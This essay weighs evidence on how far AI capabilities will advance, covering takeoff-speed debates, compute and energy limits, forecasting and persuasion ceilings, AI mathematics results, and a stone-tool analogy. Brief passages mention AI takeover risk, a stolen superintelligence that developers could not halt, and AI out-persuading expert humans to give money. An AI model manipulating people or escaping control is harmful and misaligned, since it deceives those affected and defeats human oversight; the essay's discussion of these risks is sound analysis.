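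The third was in 3D modelling and game design, in September and October. In August, Fable 5 had built Willison a game about a raccoon heist that looked like a real game but played badly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra did better, but its game was dull after 90 seconds. Opus 5.5 spent 12 hours playtesting and rebalancing his strategy game, and he found the new version deeply entertaining.

These are one experienced user's impressions. He didn't give every model the same game and instructions, so some of the improvement may have come from the 12 hours of testing rather than from a better model. In late November he still couldn't decide whether Claude Fable 5.2 was a fourth inflection point or another incremental improvement.

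### Predicting which tasks come next

It is often hard to tell which tasks a gain on a general measure will make possible. In a comment on the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, the writer Gwern gives the example of Penn Treebank scores, where lower is better. A model that scores 0.80 is useful, while one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy, but nothing about the scores explains why. He adds that researchers at OpenAI may have believed in 2015 that larger models would be better, but they couldn't have said at what size the models would become interesting.

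Yudkowsky argues against the gradual view. If the smooth trend lines have no known relation to the abilities that matter, he says, it is unclear what it means to expect those abilities to improve gradually. He suspects a "shell game", in which people point to a smooth line and then expect something else to be smooth. Christiano replies that he is happy to use gradual trends to forecast the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or its score on any current benchmark. If those are the wrong measures, he thinks his critics should propose better ones.

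Extrapolation depends on knowing beforehand how hard a task is compared with the tasks that models already do. METR's time horizon provides such a scale for software tasks. If β in its formula is set to 1 for simplicity, a model with a one-hour horizon completes a 16-hour task 6% of the time, and a successor with twice the horizon does so 11% of the time. For a 1,000-hour task, the chances are 0.1% and 0.2%. The successor will therefore almost certainly still fail at most 1,000-hour tasks, but after ten doublings of the first model's horizon, the chance of success would be about even. Willison had no such scale for making games fun, so there was nothing to extrapolate.

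The conclusion of the numbered argument is therefore true only in a strict sense. Earlier failures don't prove that the next model will fail, but they make failure likely when a task is far beyond current models. Someone can have good grounds for saying that AI won't do a particular thing next year, but they would need to know a ceiling to say that it never will.

### What follows from not knowing the ceiling

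Not knowing where the ceiling is doesn't show that it is high. Suppose the best model today scores 100 on some scale, models gain ten points a year until they reach the ceiling, and a forecaster thinks the ceiling is equally likely to be 105, 120, 150 or 300. She should put the chance that models reach 110 next year at 75%, but the chance that they reach 200 in ten years at only 25%. If they do reach 110, she can rule out the lowest ceiling, and the chance of reaching 200 rises to a third. Continued progress is therefore some evidence of a high ceiling.

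A progress chart is of limited help in predicting where progress will stop, because curves with very different ceilings can fit the same early data. A steady trend can also hide ceilings that researchers have already hit. Gwern describes progress as a stack of S-curves, in which one method levels off and another takes over. Go programs that relied only on Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations, stopped improving well below the level of human champions. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would still have been right, but only because AlphaGo added neural networks in time.

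The argument justifies wide uncertainty and very little confidence in lists of things AI will never do. It gives no more support to people who are sure that AI will soon do everything. Informed people disagree a good deal. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Patel reports that Erdil saw around a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo over 50%, of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would make AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They still agreed that the difference between their probabilities wasn't huge, and that the world needs a plan in either case.

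### How much time a gradual rise leaves

If progress is gradual, people should be able to see dangerous AI coming, test weaker systems first and win governments' support. Those who expect a threshold reply that even a smooth curve can leave very little time for this. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about a better benchmark score, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. Someone who later found the right scale would see the same rate of progress in both years.

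The time could be even shorter if AI does more and more of the research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* discusses Tom Davidson's work on how AI might speed up its own development. It explains that a "slow" takeoff can be quick in ordinary terms because early AIs speed up research a little and later ones speed it up many times over.

Suppose that each of four stages of progress would take human researchers a year, and that AI makes the work 1.1, 1.5, 3 and 10 times as fast. The stages then take about 11 months, 8 months, 4 months and 5 weeks. Each stage has useful forerunners, as Christiano's argument requires. But a government that needed a year to prepare, and began at the end of the first stage, would be ready only when the last stage was about to begin.

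In a November 2026 interview, Christiano gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He said the most obvious error in his past predictions was that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". He also thought the data were consistent with the pace of progress having roughly doubled over the previous 6 to 12 months (*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026). That commentary describes his picture of the future as remarkably close, apart from the timing, to what he might have described in 2016. His main short-term worry is that AI is automating more and more of its own development, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of the work that goes into it, a process that doesn't require a sudden break.

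He doesn't claim much precision for such forecasts. In the first of his Toronto lectures, reproduced in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said that no quantitative model or set of comparable past cases yields a probability of AI taking over, so any number is a subjective opinion. He nevertheless wants AI companies to pause further work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence partway through its development, and the companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their models going wrong.

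## The case that the limits are nearer than the trend suggests

Some researchers accept that AI has improved steadily but expect it to level off soon, for different reasons. Some think language models are the wrong kind of system, while others think developers will run short of electricity, chips or money. Still others think many tasks leave little room to do better than a skilled person. These claims are largely independent. If a language model proved a famous theorem, that would be evidence against some claims about the method, but not evidence about whether developers will have enough electricity.

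### Limits of the method

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known proponent of the view that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. In a 2022 essay quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", even if it trained until the end of the universe. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes what he wants to build instead and why.

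LeCun argues that predicting words doesn't teach a system enough about cause and effect. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), turns what it observes into a description that leaves out unimportant detail, then predicts the next description rather than the next word or pixel. If it also learns how actions change the description, it can compare the likely results of several actions before taking one. A robot using a version called V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command. LeCun left Meta and started a company, AMI Labs, to develop such systems, and several other researchers have left leading AI companies to work on their own alternatives.

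Another argument is that AI systems need far more practice than people do. Florida requires learner drivers to log 50 supervised hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million, over 130,000 times as many. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because a teenager has already spent years learning to see and move, and because Waymo's cars kept driving long after they were competent. Still, it is hard to explain so large a gap by these differences alone. Waymo's system isn't a language model, so if the need for so much practice is a limit, it applies to more than the systems LeCun criticises.

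Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, has a milder view. He calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". He also thinks today's models generalise much worse than people do, and that this is a fundamental problem. But he has a higher opinion of prediction than LeCun does. In 2023 he argued that a network has to learn about the world a text describes to predict the text accurately.

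In her *Yale Review* essay, Melanie Mitchell takes the models' odd mistakes as evidence that they generalise poorly. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The kiwis' size doesn't affect the answer, which is 190. All the models tested did substantially worse on such variations than on the original problems. Mitchell infers that whatever picture of the world these models have, it isn't like ours.

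That may be right without implying a low ceiling. An AI could be unreliable in ways no person is and still do most of what people do, particularly if it can check its own work. The strongest evidence against LeCun would be a language model that quickly mastered tasks unlike anything in its training. GPT-6 Astra's success with the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence of this, though no language model has learned to drive in 50 hours.

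What would refute LeCun is also getting harder to specify. Developers now train their models on images and by trial and error as well as on text, so leading systems no longer learn from language alone. If one of them reached human level, LeCun and Browning's sentence could still be true, but it would no longer be a reason to expect AI progress to end soon. Google DeepMind is building world models too, so the large companies may adopt whatever works. Transformer, which is sympathetic to the search for alternatives, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

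### Limits of computing power and money

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute. He argues that recent gains relied on increases in computing that developers can't keep repeating, though he doesn't claim that language models are a dead end.

Many of those gains came from training models on practice problems and from letting finished models work longer on each question. Both initially used a small share of total compute. If practice problems take up 1% of a developer's training compute, making that stage ten times as large adds only 9% to the total. Once they take up half, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A developer can therefore make rapid gains for a few years with little extra compute, then need far more for the next gain of the same kind.

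Training on text also has diminishing returns, which can be estimated from the scaling law L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, where L is the model's loss, N is its number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D. If a developer divides compute optimally between the two, the avoidable part of the loss (everything above E) is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated in 2022 that α is about 0.34 and β about 0.28, which makes that power about −0.15. Halving the avoidable loss then takes around 90 times as much compute. A developer whose compute grows fourfold every year reaches that level in a little over three years, but if growth falls to 50% a year, it takes about eleven years.

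A shortage of electricity could force such a fall. Suppose the largest training run draws one gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. If developers want four times as much compute each year, and chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, the largest run would need 23 gigawatts after three years and 190 after five. The United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. The supply of advanced chips is also hard to expand quickly, because few factories can make them and a new one takes years to build.

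All of this implies that progress will slow, not stop, when growth in spending slows, unless better algorithms make up the difference. The fast progress of 2026 isn't evidence against Ord, because his argument also predicts fast progress for as long as compute grows fast. Ramez Naam already sees flat results on OpenAI's real research tasks. Ord's argument would look wrong if compute kept growing at the old rate well past 2027, or if growth in compute slowed and the models kept improving as before. The second could happen if AI takes over much of the work of finding better algorithms, which Paul Christiano expects. At the end of 2026, it is too early to tell whether either will happen.

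### Tasks with little room at the top

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even unlimited computing power would not help with a task that people already do nearly as well as it can be done. Machines left people far behind in chess, where human limitations matter a great deal, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like chess. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

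Forecasting shows how such a limit works. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². No forecaster can remove the first term. For an event with a 70% chance:

| Forecast | Average penalty |
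|---|---|
| 50%, a pure guess | 0.25 |
| 60%, a good human forecaster | 0.22 |
| 70%, a perfect forecaster | 0.21 |

The good human forecaster already achieves three quarters of the possible improvement over guessing. An AI could gain at most another 0.01, however intelligent it was.

An AI has since won the Metaculus Cup, a tournament in which people forecast real events. This shows that skilled people won't always be ahead, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because a small advantage over many questions is enough to win a tournament. To refute it, an AI would have to repeatedly beat good human teams by a wide margin. It might do so by using more information. The 70% in the example is the best estimate from a given body of information. If an AI could read everything relevant and justifiably say 90%, the unavoidable penalty would fall from 0.21 to 0.09. How far an AI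 could surpass human forecasters depends on how much people overlook, and nobody has measured that well.

The evidence on persuasion is more damaging to the case for nearby limits. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The comparison with experts matters because beating ordinary people would have been little evidence about a ceiling near expert level. The use of real money also matters, because people may report a change of mind that they wouldn't pay for.

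If canvassers had been close to the limit of persuasion, nothing could have been nearly three times as effective. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that giving to charity isn't acting against one's own interests, and that a donation matters much less than handing over one's savings or a password. That is a fair defence of their prediction as worded, but a weaker defence of the reasoning behind it, that people are already near the limit in such tasks.

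### Experiments, adoption and building things

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a very capable AI would change the world slowly, because somebody has to turn a new method into products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories around them. In a related argument, The Yale Review calls AI a "normal" technology because it resembles writing, printing or the internet more than it resembles a person.

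Experiments can take up most of the time in a project. Suppose a new drug needs two years of analysis and design and eight years of laboratory work and trials. If AI does the analysis and design in an afternoon, the drug still takes eight years, so the project is only 1.25 times as fast. To do much better, AI would have to shorten the trials or make some of them unnecessary. In an early attempt at this in business, Zvi reports, Colgate has replaced its market research with questions to simulated customers and claims 90% accuracy. This is weak evidence about medicine, because the figure is the company's own and measures how well it predicts shoppers' opinions.

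Rapid adoption throughout the economy would count against Narayanan and Kapoor, and so far the record is mixed. Zvi reports that purchases by AI agents grew 80-fold in three months, but from such a small base that the effect on the wider economy hasn't been noticeable. These limits apply to AI's effect on the world, and they would hold even if there were no limit to what the models could do.

A Dyson sphere, which Epoch AI has discussed as an example of an extreme physical feat, shows the difference in scale between thinking and building. It is a hypothetical swarm of solar collectors that would capture all the Sun's light. The Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³, so the project would mean doubling our energy supply about 44 times. That would take about 1,200 years at 2.5% annual growth, or 44 years if supply doubled every year. Each doubling would require mining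 material and making and launching collectors. Better designs could make doublings much faster, and the main sign of this would be factories that build more factories. An AI's success at writing proofs or programs is very little evidence of how quickly it could do this physical work.

### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Supposed limits have fallen fastest in mathematics, which is also where outsiders can best check that they have fallen. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and released a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. Faulty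 problems may explain some of the early failures, but the corrections can't account for most of a rise that large.

Experts' expectations changed less quickly. When AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt said this obviously did not mean that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison, 2025). Olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on a problem, while research takes months or years. Litt listed possible obstacles, including long-term planning, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, but added that AI might soon overcome some of them.

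In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that an unreleased version of Claude had made a significant advance on the distribution of prime numbers but had not brought the Riemann hypothesis any closer to a solution. Around the same time, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* said AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

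On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, a formula connected with the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other complex numbers. Riemann conjectured that all these other zeros have real part one half. If so, the number of primes below a given number stays as close as possible to the formula that estimates it. In 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed the conjecture for trillions of these zeros, but checking zeros individually can't prove it for all of them.

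### Which of the results have been checked

The proof was one of several announcements that autumn, and outsiders have checked some far more thoroughly than others. The table draws on Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, Zvi, and Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and a "blowup" is a point where the speed in the equations becomes infinite.

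| Result | Announced | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force (OpenAI) | September 8 | OpenAI published a Lean proof; the Clay Mathematics Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and is reviewing it |
| Blowups in related fluid equations (Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge) | September 8 | The two reported Lean proofs of three results and held back a fourth until its check finished |
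| Hundreds of results on open problems (OpenAI) | October | Many have Lean proofs; OpenAI said the rest could contain errors |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | November 20 | Independent specialists have certified it |
| Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | November 20 | Nobody outside could fully check it, because the paper came without a necessary data file |
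| VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem (Anthropic) | November | Zvi mentions no outside check |

The Riemann proof is therefore the best case to rely on. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, which no person could read in full. A Lean check shows only that the code proves the statement written in it, so someone also has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier. Within a day, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its library of mathematics, had checked both the code and the statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in the proof.

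Lean, like any software, has had bugs, so the groups ran several independent checkers, some written in other programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that one checker is unlikely to share another's bug. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. The groups also tested an exported copy so that nothing hidden in the original files could interfere.

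Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed log. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, all 175,187 parts of the library compiled without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that the five main theorems matched their intended statements. The code also proves a generalised Riemann hypothesis, but only for the family of functions named after Dirichlet.

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version about 76,000 lines long. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking it the next day and found no errors. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told the *New York Times* that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the result.

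Maynard has pointed out that nobody yet fully understands the proof. Rubinstein's account of its ideas ran to 265 pages in late November and still had gaps. The Clay institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement historic and says that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous.

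Claude also had a human collaborator, Alpöge, who describes how they divided the work in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of transformations. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be and, near the end, "far outpaced" him. He admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude did. So this is strong evidence that AI can make decisive contributions to the hardest research, but weaker evidence that it could have chosen the approach itself.

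### Why mathematics may be a special case

Anyone who said in 2025 that language models could not contribute to a proof of this importance was wrong. But passing one supposed limit doesn't prove there are no others.

Mathematics is also unusually easy to train for. Scientific American links AI companies' interest in the field to its objectivity. Because software can check a Lean proof without a human judge, a developer can run a huge number of attempts and train on the correct ones at little cost. Two of the obstacles Litt lists, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, hardly arise here, so AI may have overcome the others without having to face these two.

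Deciding which questions are worth asking has no such marker. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying after the company's results that "we still haven't solved math", because Astra wasn't building new branches of the subject. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who goes further and compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, an achievement in helicopter technology but not in mountaineering. Her objection is to calling the work mathematics, and it doesn't imply a limit on what AI can prove.

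Prose may be a better place to look for this kind of limit, because no one can grade prose automatically. In the same roundup that covered the Riemann proof, Zvi called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. But Simon Willison had held much the same view of AI's ability to design a fun game, which also can't be graded automatically, until Opus 5.5 designed one.

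## What early toolmaking revealed about later achievements

People who think AI's present failures reveal little about its limits sometimes use an analogy with the Stone Age. An observer in East Africa about three million years ago could have watched small-brained apes knock sharp flakes off stones. Nothing about the flakes would have suggested that the apes' descendants would walk on the moon. What AI models do today may likewise reveal very little about what later ones will do.

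The analogy shows that crude tools didn't rule out space travel, since one success is enough to prove that. Whether it also shows that the observer should have expected space travel depends on how often toolmakers get that far and how they do it.

### Two versions of the analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky told an early version of this story in *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. An imaginary observer considers the animals of five million years ago. The predators have teeth and claws, and their prey have shells, horns and poisons. Our ancestors, whom Yudkowsky calls the Squishy Things, have only soft fingers. The observer reasons that they will never cut stone, because that takes steel and their bodies can't produce any. They will never melt metal, because their bodies aren't hot enough, and they can't alter DNA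 with such big fingers. Even if they could evolve such powers, the observer thinks, it would take millions of years.

The observer considers only what the animals' bodies can do and overlooks that they could use one tool to make another. He also assumes that abilities change only as fast as bodies evolve. An editorial writer at the *New York Times* made much the same mistake in October 1903, ten weeks before the Wright brothers flew. He compared the development of the flying machine to the evolution of birds and guessed that it might take one million to ten million years.

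Yudkowsky was answering people who thought an AI could do nothing interesting over the Internet without a robot body. In the essay, he emphasized how many different things intelligence can do, and he didn't forecast how fast AI would improve.

The more recent version is about timing. If Anyone Builds It compares waiting until AI surpasses people to watching early hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) make fire and saying, "Wake me up when they're halfway to the moon." Hominids finished the trip two days after reaching the halfway point, which had taken them millions of years to reach.

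This contrast holds for distance, but it depends heavily on that choice of measure. A chart of the greatest height anyone had reached would be almost flat for millions of years and then shoot up. A chart of the knowledge needed for a moon landing would look very different, because engineers had done nearly all the work before launch.

Even so, the last stage was short. The first powered flight was in 1903 and the first moon landing was in 1969, 66 years later. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, so those 66 years are about 0.002% of the time since they were made.

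### The stone-tool record

The oldest known tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, include sharp flakes over ten centimetres long and stones for pounding (Key 2026, *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*). Archaeologists are unlikely to have found the first tools, and Key estimates statistically from the dates of known sites that toolmaking began about 3.9 million years ago.

By about 2.9 million years ago, toolmakers were striking flakes from a stone held in the hand, a tradition archaeologists call Oldowan. About 1.75 million years ago, some began to shape stones on both faces into hand-axes and cleavers, known as Acheulean tools. Hominins were still making hand-axes over a million years later. Other inventions came at long intervals. Hominins were regularly making bone tools by 1.5 million years ago, certainly using fire by 780,000 years ago, and making wooden spears and digging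 sticks by 400,000 years ago.

In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined the dates of 91 Oldowan sites in Africa to find out whether early hominins ever forgot how to make stone tools. The record has four gaps of roughly 90,000 to 180,000 years with no known sites. The researchers tested whether each gap was surprisingly long given the spacing of the sites before or after it. None was, and the tools on either side were similar. They inferred from this and earlier studies that toolmaking continued unbroken from 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago. But each test used only five or ten sites, so it could easily have missed a real break. The tests also can't rule out that hominins kept losing the technique and reinventing it.

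Progress within this period was uneven. Some tools from 2.56 million years ago are about as complex as others from nearly a million years later, so a group could make unusually advanced tools for its time without others catching up. An observer who watched toolmaking for a million years and predicted that it would continue as before would usually have been right, and badly wrong only much later.

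Brains grew from about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus* to about 1,350 in people today, at different rates in different species. Key builds on a hypothesis by Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler to describe a possible feedback loop in which tools gave hominins richer food, the food provided energy for larger brains, and larger brains allowed better tools and more complex foraging. Much of this is still conjecture. If it is right, improvement led to further improvement, as in Yudkowsky's account of AI, but the loop ran for nearly two million years before anyone farmed.

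### Counting the steps in a tool

Tools eventually became too complex for one person to invent. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) tried to date this change by counting the steps needed to make each kind of tool. They define cumulative culture as improvements that people learn from one another and add to over generations.

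To estimate how many steps a toolmaker can manage without inherited knowledge, they used the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, the work of people who had never made stone tools before, and experiments in which stones were struck at random. These took between one and six steps. The table combines the figures in Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) and Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*.

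| Age of the tools | Steps | Compared with 1–6 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years | 2–4 | Within the range |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years | 4–7 | Slightly above it at most |
| Less than 600,000 years | 5–18 | Often far above it |

Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago. The minimum number of steps in making a tool rose only from four to five. The maximum rose from four to seven during the 1.2 million years of the middle period, and from seven to 18 during the last 600,000 years. The later rise was about seven times as fast, so in this report's terms it is an acceleration rather than a single jump.

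The comparison is rough, because archaeologists have found more sites from recent periods, and a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually complex tool. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, Paige (2022) examined 1,197 collections of tools. The evidence favoured a speed-up within the last million years, but he warned that the date was sensitive to the oversampling of recent sites and to errors in dating and measuring the tools. He also concluded that hominins already relied on cumulative culture about two million years ago, because some of their tools were unlikely to have resulted from random striking. In 2024, he and Perreault instead dated this reliance to about 600,000 years ago.

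*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* also places the earliest evidence of cumulative culture in the later period, between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. It points out that late Acheulean tools and stone-tipped spears are extremely hard to learn to make just by watching. But Alex Mesoudi, an anthropologist quoted by Scientific American, notes that ropes, nets and wooden structures could be older and have left no trace. The date of 600,000 years ago is therefore better evidence that cumulative culture existed by then than of when it started.

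Passing six steps also doesn't prove that something in the toolmakers changed abruptly. The researchers derived that cutoff from their comparisons, and a gradual improvement in learning could carry toolmakers past it. Suppose a learner copies each step correctly 95% of the time. He gets a five-step tool right 77% of the time, but an 18-step tool only 40%. If his accuracy rises to 98.6% per step, he can copy the 18-step tool as reliably as he used to copy the five-step one. Better teaching could produce such an improvement. Key cites experiments in which people learned stone toolmaking better when someone taught them, especially with language.

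### Whether modern behaviour came suddenly

Archaeologists have had a similar dispute about art, ornaments and other behaviour they regard as modern. Many used to think it appeared all at once, between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford, suggested that a genetic change in the brain caused it.

In *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed the idea that modern human behavior appeared suddenly. They argued that archaeologists had relied too heavily on Europe, where modern humans arrived late and brought many of their skills with them. In Africa, blades, pigments, bone tools, fishing and long-distance exchange appeared at different times and places, some of them over 200,000 years ago. If McBrearty and Brooks are right, the change looked sudden because archaeologists were studying a place where the skills arrived already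 developed. AI progress can look sudden to the public for a similar reason when a company keeps a model private for months before releasing it.

More recent research has not settled the matter. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) assessed how people would have had to teach each of 103 Stone Age skills and practices. They think hominins could explain things to one another at least 600,000 years ago, perhaps with both gestures and words, and that the tipping point for modern language came between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago.

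Colagè and d'Errico also review evidence about the later date. Robert Kelly and colleagues tested whether better preservation could explain the rapid increase in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago, and concluded that the increase was real. But Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes found that African foragers living today may leave little lasting trace of their symbolic behaviour. A lack of ornaments at an old site is therefore weak evidence that its inhabitants couldn't think symbolically.

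Researchers have proposed turning points about 2 million, 600,000, 200,000 to 100,000, and 50,000 to 40,000 years ago. Some of these dates are compatible, because they refer to different abilities. But even with tools and skulls to study, researchers don't agree on which change mattered most. This disagreement supports *If Anyone Builds It*'s claim that people may be unable to tell how close AI is to a threshold. It also gives some support to people who doubt that humans crossed any single threshold.

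The archaeological record best fits a mixture of the threshold and gradual views. Brains grew gradually, and hominins kept making simple tools alongside complex ones, but the most complex tools improved much faster in the last 600,000 years. There may have been a threshold in how accurately people could pass on what they knew. If so, its effects developed over hundreds of thousands of years, far too slowly to be called an explosion.

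### What the observer would have needed to know

An observer of early toolmaking would have needed some physics to predict the moon landing. Whether a rocket can leave the Earth depends on gravity and the energy in its fuel, and the observer could not have learned about either by studying stone tools.

He would also have needed to know what the toolmakers could have learned from a culture that did not yet exist. A tool shows what somebody did, which may be far less than they could have done with good teachers. A better test would have been to teach a young toolmaker and see how much the pupil could learn. Researchers ran a similar test with a bonobo called Kanzi, who learned to strike usable flakes from stone. The equivalent for AI is elicitation, which developers can repeat thousands of times with the same model.

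People studying AI have another advantage over the observer. Vinding quotes Ramez Naam's argument that mathematics and physics can describe the limits of even a computer built from an entire solar system. Signals can't travel faster than light, for example, so communication between its distant parts would be delayed. The observer could have known far less about the limits of spacecraft. But knowing these limits hardly helps forecast next year's model, which will be nowhere near them.

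### Objections and replies

An observer who predicted space travel for every species that made stone tools would nearly always have been wrong. We remember the toolmakers whose descendants reached the moon because we are those descendants. Up to 15 hominin species lived during the Oldowan period, according to Key, and several of them probably made tools. Archaeologists found teeth of *Paranthropus*, a relative of our ancestors, with the 2.9-million-year-old tools at Nyayanga in Kenya. *Paranthropus* died out about a million years ago. Neanderthals also died out, although their tools took nine to 13 steps to make and some were more complex than those of humans at the time.

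This is a serious problem for the strong conclusion but not for the weak one, since a single success proves that crude tools don't rule out great achievements. Extinction is also a poor model for failure in AI, because engineers whose method fails can adopt a rival company's, whereas *Paranthropus* could not acquire a human brain. If the question is whether any AI will reach some level, one success is enough, even if most attempts fail.

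A different objection is that reaching the moon was a collective achievement. About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, using mathematics, metallurgy and chemistry that others had developed over centuries. If Vinding is right about culture, the progress from stone flakes to rockets is weak evidence of how much more capable an individual mind can become, and a smarter AI might achieve little on its own.

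One reply is that AI models start with much of the culture that hominins lacked, because developers train them on a large share of what people have written. This helps both sides of the dispute, since AI can't repeat the step from no science to some, but it also doesn't need 600,000 years to build up the knowledge. Vinding himself calls the growth of human knowledge and technology "a story of recursive self-improvement". He means society as a whole, but many AI systems that shared their discoveries might improve in the same way.

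Finally, AI is engineered, which is Christiano's reason for doubting comparisons with evolution. AI developers also test every new model, whereas no one kept records of stone tools as they improved. Extending the early stone-tool trend would have led an observer to expect almost no change for a million years, while extending the trend in METR's time horizon already leads to forecasts of rapid progress. The analogy is therefore a good reply to someone who declares a permanent limit based on one model's failures, but a poor one to someone who has studied the trend and argues, as Toby Ord does, that a particular cause of progress will run out.

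Good measurement can still leave room for surprises, because benchmarks cover only the abilities that researchers thought to test. Someone who had carefully measured the sharpness of stone flakes for a million years would still have known very little about language.

### Longer ladders do not reach the moon

A well-known argument against expecting human-level AI soon also involves the moon. Building longer ladders gets a person closer to the moon, but no ladder will ever reach it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks developed this comparison in more detail in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020).

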